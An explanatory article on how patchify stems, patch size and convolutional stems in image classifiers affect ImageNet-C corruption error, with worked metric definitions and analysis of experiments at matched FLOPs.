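# Patch Stems, Patch Size and Convolutional Stems: Their Effect on Image Corruption Error

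## Input layers of image classifiers and how corruption error is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are sequences of layers that each turn one array of numbers into another. The first few layers, called the stem, shrink the image from raw pixels to a coarser grid and pass the result to the main blocks, where most of the computation happens.

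Some stems cut the image into separate squares, while others slide small overlapping filters across it. This choice may affect how often a network fails on damaged images, meaning photographs with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression that a person would still recognise easily. Testing this requires a standard set of damaged images and a score for errors on that set. It also requires keeping track of what else changes when the stem changes, which is the hardest part.

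### Three stems on a 224×224 image

The stems below all take a colour image of 224×224 pixels, stored as 224×224×3 numbers, and consist mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of learned weights across the image. At each stop, it computes one number per output channel by multiplying the pixels under the window by that channel's weights and adding up the products. The stride is the distance in pixels between stops. If the window is wider than the stride, neighbouring stops share pixels.

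The classic stem belongs to ResNet, a family of convolutional networks from 2015. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, describe it as a 7×7 convolution with stride 2, followed by a max pool. The convolution turns the 224×224 image into a 112×112 grid with 64 channels, using 7×7×3×64 = 9,408 weights. The max pool then moves a 3×3 window over that grid with stride 2 and keeps the largest value in each channel, leaving a 56×56 grid. Each position on this grid depends on an 11×11 block of pixels, and the blocks start only 4 pixels apart, so neighbouring positions share much of their input. Later layers halve the grid's width and height three more times, to 7×7.

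A patchify stem shrinks the image in a single step. It cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, p pixels on a side, and multiplies the pixels of each square by the same matrix of learned weights. This operation is a p×p convolution with stride p, and many papers call it patch embedding. The vision transformer (ViT) normally uses p = 16. A 224×224 image then becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 squares, and the stem turns each square into one vector, called a token, which the transformer processes. One square holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, and the base-size ViT uses vectors of length 768, so the matrix has 768×768 = 589,824 weights.

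Other networks use the same stem with much smaller squares. The Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt both use p = 4, which produces a 56×56 grid, the same size as ResNet's. Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, by changing a ResNet step by step to resemble Swin. In the smallest ConvNeXt, the stem outputs 96 channels and has only 4×4×3×96 = 4,608 weights.

The convolutional stem replaces the patch layer of a transformer with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, set out a simple version. Every 3×3 layer either has stride 2 and doubles the number of channels, or has stride 1 and leaves the number alone. A normalisation step and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, follow each of these layers. A final 1×1 convolution matches the output to the vector length that the transformer expects.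 For a model of about 4 billion FLOPs (arithmetic operations per image) the stack runs as follows:

- 224×224×3 pixels become a 112×112 grid with 48 channels
- the 112×112 grid becomes 56×56 with 96 channels
- the 56×56 grid becomes 28×28 with 192 channels
- the 28×28 grid becomes 14×14 with 384 channels
- the 1×1 convolution keeps the 14×14 grid and outputs 196 tokens of length 384

The transformer therefore receives as many tokens as it would from a patchify stem with p = 16. However, each token depends on a 31×31 block of pixels, and the blocks start 16 pixels apart, so neighbouring blocks overlap by 15 pixels. The stack also contains several ReLU steps, whereas a patch layer is linear. The stack has about 1.02 million weights and uses roughly 435 million multiply-adds, compared with 294,912 weights and 58 million multiply-adds for a patch layer with the same output size.

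The overlapping patch embedding falls between these designs. It is a single patch layer whose window is wider than its stride, such as a 7×7 window that moves 4 pixels at a time. Designers use overlap partly to limit aliasing, the false coarse patterns that appear when a layer samples an image too sparsely without smoothing it first.

### Patch size and the cost of a transformer

Patch size looks like a minor setting of the first layer, but in a vision transformer it fixes the cost of everything that follows. A 224×224 image yields N = (224/p)² tokens, so halving p quadruples N. Each block of the transformer then does two things with the tokens. In self-attention, every token compares itself with every other token and takes in a weighted mixture of them. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. For tokens of length d, and with the usual fourfold widening inside the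 small network, a block needs about

$$12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$$

multiply-adds. The part proportional to N comes from the matrices that transform single tokens (4Nd² in the attention step and 8Nd² in the small network). The part proportional to N² comes from comparing and mixing all the pairs.

The table applies this formula to a base-size ViT with 12 blocks and d = 768. The token count includes the one extra token that ViT adds for class prediction. A multiplication and the addition after it count as one FLOP, as is common.

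| Patch size p | Grid | Image tokens | Weights in the patch layer | FLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7×7 | 49 | 2,359,296 | 4.4 billion |
| 16 | 14×14 | 196 | 589,824 | 17.6 billion |
| 8 | 28×28 | 784 | 147,456 | 78.1 billion |
| 4 | 56×56 | 3,136 | 36,864 | 448 billion |

Liu and colleagues list the same 17.6 billion FLOPs for the p = 16 model. Successive halvings of p multiply the compute by about 4.0, 4.4 and 5.7. The factor stays close to four while the term in N dominates, but the pairwise term grows sixteenfold with each halving and overtakes the term in N at 6d tokens (4,608 here). Larger images raise the compute in the same way. At 384×384 pixels, the p = 16 model needs 55.5 billion FLOPs in Liu and colleagues' table. Swin can use p = 4 only because it restricts attention to windows of 7×7 tokens and merges tokens as the network gets deeper.

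The patch layer multiplies every pixel value by d weights whatever the patch size, so it takes about 116 million operations in every row of the table. Matching two models on parameter count can hide a large difference in total computation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that the large ViT has about 307 million parameters and needs about 15 billion FLOPs with p = 32, while with p = 16 it has about 305 million parameters and needs about 61 billion FLOPs.

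### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruption algorithms, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million images in all (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019).

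The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: low or high contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

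The mildest severities hardly alter an image, and the strongest can nearly destroy it. Where possible, the algorithms also vary the corruption between images, so each photograph gets different fog. The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage, which matters when interpreting noise results.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists a later benchmark with ten other distortions, such as Perlin noise and checkerboard patterns.

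The benchmark measures a classifier's average error on corrupted images. Adversarial robustness is a separate property that concerns the worst small change an attacker can find for a particular network. A classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

The raw material of every score is top-1 error, the percentage of images on which the classifier's single best guess is wrong. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a classifier's error on corruption type c at severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the convolutional network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. The corruption error for type c is

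$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of $CE_c$. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. The choice of AlexNet is arbitrary, as the two authors say themselves, but it does affect the weighting. AlexNet's average error runs from 56.5% under changes in brightness to 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a model's raw error by one point therefore lowers its corruption error by about 1.8 points for brightness and only 1.1 for impulse noise.

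Because mCE mixes two things, general skill at classification and resistance to damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add a second score. It replaces each error by the rise in error above the clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}$, which is the classifier's error on the undamaged validation images:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

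The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruption types. The paper prints the formula without the brackets, but its published results can be reproduced only by subtracting the clean error at every severity.

The two scores can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, with the same figures for every corruption type. Model A misclassifies 20% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, and Model B misclassifies 30% and 64%.

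- mCE: A scores 60/80 = 75%, B scores 64/80 = 80%, so A is better.
- Relative mCE: A scores (60 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 100%, B scores (64 − 30)/(80 − 40) = 85%, so B is better.

A is the better choice for labeling foggy photographs because it makes fewer mistakes on them. B's accuracy drops less, partly because it was lower to begin with. Relative mCE is therefore not useful by itself for choosing a model. A program that guesses at random is wrong on 99.9% of images, clean or corrupted, so its relative mCE is zero even though its mCE is about 129%.

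The reversal also happens with real networks. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50 (a ResNet with 50 layers) has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, which is slightly worse. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its lead under corruption is slightly smaller than that gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the gains in corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements".

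Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because some papers don't divide by AlexNet's error. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average error and the mCE, and notes that researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. Other papers are less clear about which measure they use. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives an ImageNet-C score of 42.8 for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with p = 16, while *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives the same model an mCE of 54.6. The two figures are 48.4 and 62.0 for the smallest Swin, and 37.9 and 48.5 for the base-size DeiT. The first figure is about 0.78 times the second in each case, and AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%, so Wang and colleagues' scores are almost certainly plain average errors.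 Scores can be compared within either paper's table but not between the two.

### Matching on clean accuracy and on compute

If a new stem lowers a network's mCE by three points but also raises its clean accuracy (the percentage of undamaged validation images it labels correctly), the network may simply have become a better classifier, and any other way of reaching the same clean accuracy might have lowered mCE just as much. Matching on clean accuracy, which means comparing networks that do equally well on undamaged images, removes this explanation. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, for example, DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50, both descendants of ResNet, each have a clean error of 22.9%, but their mCEs are 66.4% and 68.2%, a difference that clean accuracy cannot explain.

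Exact matches are rare, so researchers often use a trend line instead. They plot accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy for a set of ordinary models and fit a curve. Effective robustness is the amount by which a new model's accuracy under corruption exceeds what the curve predicts from its clean accuracy:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy under shift} - \text{accuracy predicted from clean accuracy}$$

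A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Three models are enough for a rough version of the calculation, using mCE instead of accuracy. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, clean error falls from 30.2% to 23.9% and mCE from 84.7% to 76.7%, or about 1.3 points of mCE for each point of clean error. A line through these two models predicts an mCE of about 78.9% for DenseNet-121, whose clean error is 25.6%. Its measured mCE is 73.4%, about 5.5 points better than predicted, even though its clean error is higher than ResNet-50's. Two models are too few for a reliable trend line, and the result always depends on which models are chosen as the baseline. Relative mCE avoids that choice by fixing the rate at one point of corrupted error per point of clean error, whereas effective robustness uses a rate fitted to data.

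Comparing models with matched FLOPs also helps separate the effect of patch size from the effect of extra compute. Bigger networks of the same design tend to make fewer errors on corrupted images. DenseNet-161's mCE is seven points lower than DenseNet-121's, and ResNeXt-101's is six points lower than ResNeXt-50's. A ViT with p = 8 needs more than four times as much compute as the same ViT with p = 16, so a lower mCE at p = 8 might come from the extra compute, which could equally have been used for more blocks or longer vectors.

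Researchers therefore offset a change in the stem's computation by changing another part of the network. Xiao and colleagues design their convolutional stem to use about as much computation as one transformer block, then remove one block. Their base-size model goes from 12 blocks and 17.5 billion FLOPs to 11 blocks and 17.7 billion, and training time per epoch barely changes (11.5 minutes before, 11.4 after). Wang and colleagues add blocks when they put patchify stems into ResNets, because large patches reduce the computation in later layers. With FLOPs matched this way, they find that larger patches lower corruption error but also somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

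Networks with similar FLOPs can run at different speeds. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same graphics processor, the large ConvNeXt (34.4 billion FLOPs) processed 146.8 images per second, while EfficientNet-B7, another convolutional network (37.0 billion FLOPs), processed 55.1. FLOPs are still the usual measure because they do not depend on the hardware.

The training recipe (the data augmentation, optimiser and number of passes through the data) also has to stay fixed, because it can change mCE more than most architecture changes do. Mao and colleagues list the same ResNet-50 at 76.7% with ordinary training, 65.3% with the augmentation method AugMix and 53.6% with another, DeepAugment. Pinto and colleagues object that using one recipe for every network can handicap a design that needs a different one. This concern is fair when the networks differ greatly, but smaller when only the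 stem differs.

No experiment can change only the stem, because a smaller patch or a stack of convolutions adds compute that must be removed from another layer to keep total FLOPs equal. The practical question is how much, if at all, a patchify stem, a different patch size or a convolutional stem changes error on corrupted images when clean accuracy, FLOPs and training recipe are matched as closely as possible.

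## Patch stems of different sizes placed in ResNets

Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the stem's effect on ImageNet-C error. They put patchify stems with patch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 into four ResNet variants and trained every network with the same recipe at nearly equal FLOPs. The 4×4 patches did not help. The 8×8 patches lowered error on corrupted images by about two points without changing clean accuracy. The 16×16 patches lowered that error by about five points but also lowered clean accuracy by one to two points.

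### The dispute behind the experiment

Wang and colleagues were responding to an earlier study that shares two authors with theirs. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with the small transformer DeiT-S. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images), the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% for the ResNet, 76.8% for DeiT-S), but their ImageNet-C scores were 57.9 and 48.0. Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the ResNet's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. The best combination scored 52.3, with a clean accuracy of 75.7%. They also trained ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S (knowledge distillation), which gave a score of 54.2.

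Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer owed its robustness to its self-attention-like architecture. But DeiT-S and ResNet-50 also have different stems, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of the patch layer from that of attention. They came close to testing the stem's effect when they fed the output of a small ResNet into a very small transformer, replacing the patch layer with convolutions. This hybrid beat ResNet-50 on two other test sets but remained less robust than DeiT-S.

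Bai and colleagues label these scores mCE, but they are on the same scale as those of Wang and colleagues, so they are almost certainly plain average errors too. Below, "ImageNet-C error" means this plain average, and one point of it corresponds to about 1.3 points of mCE.

### Four ResNets at the cost of a small transformer

Under the same 300-epoch recipe, an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 78.4% clean accuracy with 4.1 billion FLOPs, while DeiT-S reaches 79.8% with 4.6 billion. To get a closer match to DeiT-S, Wang and colleagues built four stronger ResNets by changing the block that the network repeats. All four use depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and so needs far less computation than an ordinary convolution.

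- ResNet-DW keeps the usual order of a 1×1 convolution that narrows the channels, a 3×3 convolution and a 1×1 convolution that widens them again, but makes the 3×3 step depthwise.
- ResNet-Inverted-DW reverses the widths, so the middle of the block has four times as many channels as its ends.
- ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW moves the depthwise step to the start of the inverted block, as ConvNeXt does.
- ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW moves it to the end of the inverted block.

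Because these blocks needed less compute, Wang and colleagues widened the stages from 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels to 96, 192, 384 and 768, then adjusted the number of blocks in the third stage until each network needed 4.5 to 4.8 billion FLOPs.

They trained with the unmodified DeiT recipe, which uses 300 epochs, the AdamW optimiser, cosine learning rate decay and six methods to reduce overfitting. RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing distort, blend or blank out parts of the training images. Repeated augmentation shows the network several altered copies of the same image, and stochastic depth skips blocks at random.

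With their original stems, the four ResNets matched DeiT-S on clean images, with accuracies of 79.6% to 80.0% against 79.8%. Their ImageNet-C errors were five to seven points higher, at 47.7 to 50.1 against 42.8, even though the models had nearly equal FLOPs and the same training recipe. Wang and colleagues set out to find which parts of the transformer accounted for the gap.

A ResNet halves the width and height of its grid at the start of stages 2, 3 and 4. To make every network finish on a 7×7 grid, Wang and colleagues removed the halving at stage 2 for the P8 stem, and the halvings at stages 2 and 3 for the P16 stem. They put all the extra blocks that keep FLOPs level in stage 3.

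### Clean accuracy and corruption error from P4 to P16

Each cell below gives clean accuracy in percent, then ImageNet-C error.

| Network | Original stem | P4 | P8 | P16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 / 50.1 | 79.6 / 51.2 | 79.9 / 47.6 | 78.5 / 44.3 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 80.0 / 47.7 | 80.2 / 48.8 | 79.8 / 45.4 | 77.9 / 42.5 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.7 / 47.9 | 80.0 / 48.9 | 79.8 / 46.3 | 77.9 / 43.9 |
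| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.6 / 49.0 | 79.8 / 48.6 | 79.6 / 46.2 | 78.0 / 43.8 |

P4 raised corruption error by 1.0 to 1.1 points in three of the four networks and lowered it slightly in the fourth. Clean accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues had found the same when they gave a ResNet-50 a 4×4 patchify stem while developing ConvNeXt. Its clean accuracy rose from 79.36% to 79.51%, a change no larger than the spread between their three training runs.

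P8 came closest in these experiments to reducing corruption error without lowering clean accuracy or adding computation. In all four networks, ImageNet-C error fell by 1.6 to 2.8 points, clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original, and FLOPs were the same or lower.

P16 cut ImageNet-C error by 4.0 to 5.8 points, or roughly 5 to 7 points of mCE. That brought the ResNets to between 42.5 and 44.3, level with DeiT-S or close behind it. P16 also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so these networks no longer match DeiT-S on clean images. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of patch size on robustness as "the larger the better" and acknowledge the loss of clean accuracy. P16 is the worse choice for a ResNet that will be used mostly on good photographs.

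### The P16 gain at equal clean accuracy

The networks with a P16 stem have lower clean accuracy and lower corruption error at the same time, so better general skill at classification cannot explain the gain. It is still useful to know how large the gain is once clean accuracy is held equal, and Bai and colleagues supply the figures for a rough trend line. They trained ResNets of 50, 101 and 200 layers with the 300-epoch recipe. Clean accuracies were 78.1%, 80.2% and 82.1%, and ImageNet-C errors were 50.3, 45.8 and 40.8. A line through the smallest and the largest is

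$$\text{predicted error} = 50.3 - 2.4 \times (\text{clean accuracy} - 78.1)$$

and the ResNet with 101 layers lies about half a point from it. Each point of clean accuracy that a ResNet gains by growing therefore comes with about 2.4 points less error on corrupted images.

Wang and colleagues' four networks with their original stems do 1.4 to 3.6 points worse than this line predicts. The P8 versions range from 1.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The P16 versions are 5.0 to 8.3 points better than an ordinary ResNet of the same clean accuracy, while DeiT-S is only about 3.4 points better. Matching on clean accuracy makes the P16 gain look larger, because an ordinary ResNet that had lost one or two points of clean accuracy would also have lost two to five points on ImageNet-C.

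Three networks are weak evidence of a trend, and they differ in compute as well as accuracy. The 200-layer ResNet needs 15.1 billion FLOPs. Wang and colleagues measured an ImageNet-C error of 42.2 for their own copy of it. The ResNet-Inverted-DW with a P16 stem comes within a point of that error with less than a third of the compute, but its clean accuracy is almost four points lower.

### Grid size, depth and the convolutional stem

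Replacing a ResNet's original stem with a P16 stem changes both how the network cuts up the image and the grid sizes its stages work on. The table gives these sizes for a 224×224 input.

| Stem | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or P4 | 56×56 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
| P8 | 28×28 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 |
| P16 | 14×14 | 14×14 | 14×14 | 7×7 |

With P16, the stem does all the early downsampling at once, and three of the four stages then work at the resolution of a ViT-B/16. The network also becomes deeper. An inverted block with d channels on a grid of N positions needs about 8Nd² multiply-adds. In the original network, this is about 231 million in each of the first three stages, because the channels double whenever the grid's height and width halve. On a 14×14 grid, a block needs only 14 million in stage 1 and 58 million in stage 2. If these two stages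 keep the three and four blocks of a ResNet-50, this saves about 1.3 billion multiply-adds, enough for about six more blocks in stage 3.

The gain might come from the non-overlapping squares, the coarse grid or the extra depth. P4 uses non-overlapping squares but keeps the original grid and needs almost no extra blocks. It brings no consistent gain, so non-overlapping squares are not enough by themselves.

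In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also tested the same four networks with a convolutional stem of four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2, following the design that Xiao and colleagues proposed for transformers. This stem reduces a 224×224 image to 14×14, so the later stages work on the same grid as with P16. Total FLOPs were within 0.1 billion of the P16 versions.

| Network | Original stem | Convolutional stem | P16 |
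|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 79.7 / 50.1 | 79.6 / 48.4 | 78.5 / 44.3 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 80.0 / 47.7 | 79.9 / 46.2 | 78.1 / 42.9 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.7 / 47.9 | 79.1 / 48.4 | 77.9 / 43.9 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.6 / 49.0 | 79.3 / 49.0 | 78.0 / 43.8 |

The convolutional stem kept most of the original stem's clean accuracy, scoring 1.1 to 1.8 points above P16, but did little to reduce error on corrupted images. Compared with the original stem, it lowered ImageNet-C error by 1.7 and 1.5 points in two networks, left it unchanged in a third and raised it by 0.5 points in the fourth. P16's ImageNet-C error was 3.3 to 5.2 points lower than the convolutional stem's.

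The comparison with the convolutional stem is the most informative in the paper, although Wang and colleagues give it only a few lines. With this stem, the network keeps the coarse grid and much of the extra depth without the large patches, and most of the gain disappears. The P16 gain on ImageNet-C must therefore come mainly from the patch layer itself. A stack of convolutions uses more compute than a patch layer and leaves less for stage 3, so a small part of the difference may still come from depth.

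Stylized-ImageNet contains images whose texture conflicts with their shape, such as a cat with elephant skin, and networks that rely on texture do badly on it. ResNet-DW classified 10.6% of these images correctly with its original stem, 17.0% with P16 and 16.2% with the convolutional stem. In the other three networks, the two new stems scored within half a point of each other and 3.7 to 6.6 points above the original. Shrinking the image to a coarse grid early therefore seems to help with conflicting textures with either new stem, while the gain on corrupted images requires patches.

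The P16 row for ResNet-Inverted-DW lists 78.1% clean accuracy and 42.9 on ImageNet-C, compared with 77.9% and 42.5 in the main comparison. Every other P16 row is the same in both places. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which probably comes from training the same network twice. It is too small to change any conclusion, but it gives some idea of how reliable a single run is.

Large patches may lower clean accuracy because the stem compresses the image too much. If the stem produces the 96 channels of the first stage, a P16 layer reduces the 768 numbers in each square to 96, an eighth as many. A P8 layer reduces 192 numbers to 96, while a P4 layer turns 48 into 96, so P4 need not lose any information. The losses in clean accuracy follow the same order, with none for P4, almost none for P8, and one to two points for P16. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) also found that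 clean accuracy rose with every reduction of the patch size from 16 pixels to 1. However, compute grew as the patches shrank in those experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues held it nearly constant.

The same compression might explain the robustness. A layer with so few outputs per square has to drop most of the fine detail, and much of the damage in ImageNet-C is fine detail. Averaging over 256 pixels should suppress random noise especially, and in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) larger patches were associated with better rankings under Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues give only one ImageNet-C figure per network, averaged over all the corruptions, so we can't tell whether P16 helps with blur and fog as much as with noise.

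### What P16 adds to larger kernels and fewer layers

The stem was one of three changes that Wang and colleagues borrowed from transformers. They also enlarged the depthwise convolutions from 3×3 to 11×11 (7×7 in ResNet-Inverted-DW, where the larger size made training unstable). Finally, they kept only one activation layer (a nonlinear step such as ReLU) and one normalisation layer (which rescales the numbers that pass through it) in each block, instead of three of each. They call networks with all three changes Robust-ResNets.

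They also trained networks with only some of the changes, so we can find the effect of the P16 stem alongside different combinations of the other changes by subtraction. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy, then the change in ImageNet-C error, when P16 replaces the original stem.

| Network | No other change | With fewer layers | With fewer layers and larger kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | −1.2 / −5.8 | −0.7 / −6.3 | −1.0 / −2.9 |
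| ResNet-Inverted-DW | −2.1 / −5.2 | −1.1 / −5.3 | −1.8 / −4.6 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | −1.8 / −4.0 | −1.4 / −3.5 | −2.2 / −2.0 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | −1.6 / −5.2 | −0.8 / −5.7 | −1.4 / −2.0 |

With fewer layers, P16 gives about the same gain as it does alone, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. One starting figure in this column, an ImageNet-C error of 47.0, is doubtful. The results for ResNet-Inverted-DW with a single normalisation layer are identical to those in a row for ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, which looks like a copying error. With all its normalisation layers, ResNet-Inverted-DW had an error of 46.4, and the gain from that figure would be 4.7 points.

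With large kernels, the P16 stem's gain on corrupted images shrinks to between 2.0 and 4.6 points, and clean accuracy still falls by 1.0 to 2.2 points. In ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, the gain and loss are roughly equal, with error falling 2.0 points on corrupted images and rising 2.2 points on clean ones. Part of the lost clean accuracy may come from the P16 networks using less compute, since three of the four networks with larger kernels and the original stem need 4.9 to 5.0 billion FLOPs, while their P16 counterparts need 4.4 to 4.6 billion.

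Large kernels and large patches evidently have some of the same effects. An 11×11 convolution on a 56×56 grid spans about 44 pixels of the image, and a 3×3 convolution on a 14×14 grid spans about 48, so both let early layers combine information from a wide area. The convolutional stem does this too but hardly lowered ImageNet-C error, so this cannot be the only reason that large kernels and patches help. Once P16 was in place, enlarging the kernels as well gave no consistent gain in networks with fewer layers, changing ImageNet-C error by between −0.7 and +0.9 points. Two of the four networks did better on ImageNet-C with two of the changes than with all three, although Wang and colleagues write that the designs work even better together.

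Without a patchify stem, the other two changes, larger kernels and fewer layers, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points and cut ImageNet-C error by 1.0 to 5.4 points. These networks are 0.4 to 2.9 points worse than the trend line from Bai and colleagues' ResNets predicts, so their lower corruption error is about what one would expect from their higher clean accuracy. Adding P16 moves them at least 4.7 points to the better side of the line, so the stem is the only one of the three changes that improves robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

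### Variation between training runs

Wang and colleagues trained each Robust-ResNet three times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. The standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.2 points for clean accuracy and 0.2 to 0.6 points for ImageNet-C error.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 79.3 ± 0.1 | 41.7 ± 0.6 |
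| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-DW | 79.2 ± 0.2 | 41.9 ± 0.2 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.3 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.4 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.7 ± 0.1 | 41.8 ± 0.2 |

The networks in which only the stem changed were trained only once, so their run-to-run variation has to be estimated from these figures. If single runs vary by 0.6 points, the difference between two runs varies by about 0.85. The P16 gains of 4.0 to 5.8 points are far larger than that. The P8 gains of 1.6 to 2.8 points are less certain individually, but all four networks improved, which would rarely happen by chance. The P4 losses of about one point may be only noise.

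Results vary more between research groups than between seeds. Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with the DeiT recipe and got ImageNet-C errors of 50.3 and 51.2, respectively.

Using one recipe for every network could also bias the comparison between stems, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal this. In their 100-epoch tests, Bai and colleagues found that switching ResNet-50 from gradient descent with momentum to AdamW lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 76.4% and raised ImageNet-C error from 56.9 to 59.3. Wang and colleagues trained every network with AdamW. If AdamW suits a ResNet with its original stem less well than one with large patches, some of the measured gain comes from the recipe. Checking this would require a second set of runs with an optimiser chosen for each stem.

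### ConvNeXt-T and the value of large patches

ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt, has a 4×4 patchify stem, the size that brought no gain in the ResNets. Wang and colleagues list it at 82.1% clean accuracy and an ImageNet-C error of 41.6, with 4.5 billion FLOPs. Its accuracy is higher and its corruption error lower than those of all four ResNets in which only the stem changed to P16. The full Robust-ResNets have about the same corruption error, with three-run averages of 41.2 to 41.9, but their clean accuracy is 2.4 to 2.9 points lower.

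Large patches are therefore not necessary for low error on corrupted images at this size. ConvNeXt-T achieves low error because it is more accurate on clean images. The trend line predicts a corruption error of 40.7 from its clean accuracy, within a point of its actual error, so it has almost no effective robustness by this measure, while the Robust-ResNets have about five or six points. A user who cares about the number of mistakes would still prefer ConvNeXt-T, which makes as few as the Robust-ResNets on corrupted images and fewer on clean ones.

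The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stem, because ConvNeXt-T also differs in its normalisation, its separate layers for shrinking the grid between stages and its training. Liu and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which stops the network from becoming too certain of its answers, and with a running average of the weights. Wang and colleagues list neither among the six methods for their own networks. A ConvNeXt-T with a P16 stem, trained with its original recipe, would be a better test, but neither group trained one.

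Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW clearly outperformed ConvNeXt-T on corrupted images after Wang and colleagues retrained their networks with structural re-parameterisation. This method trains smaller convolutions alongside each large one and merges them into it afterwards, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run. The retrained network reached 80.7% clean accuracy, 1.4 points below ConvNeXt-T, and an ImageNet-C error of 38.1, 3.5 points lower than ConvNeXt-T's. The other three Robust-ResNets improved by at most 1.2 points on ImageNet-C, and one of them got slightly worse. Since Wang and colleagues applied the method only to networks with P16, the result does not show how much the stem contributed.

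Larger networks allow a fairer comparison of recipes because Wang and colleagues switched to the recipe of ConvNeXt-B, the base-size ConvNeXt, for models of about 17 billion FLOPs. Three of their four Robust-ResNets had ImageNet-C errors of 35.1 to 35.6 and clean accuracies of 81.3% to 81.9%, compared with 37.9 and 81.8% for the base-size DeiT. The fourth, built from the ResNet-DW block, was worse than DeiT on both. Liu and colleagues report an mCE of 46.8 for ConvNeXt-B, which corresponds to an ImageNet-C error of about 36.6. The three better Robust-ResNets are therefore about 1 to 1.5 points better than ConvNeXt-B on corrupted images and 1.9 to 2.5 points worse on clean ones, with about 11% more FLOPs. The pattern is similar to that of the smaller networks, but the lead on corrupted images is based on single runs and a converted score.

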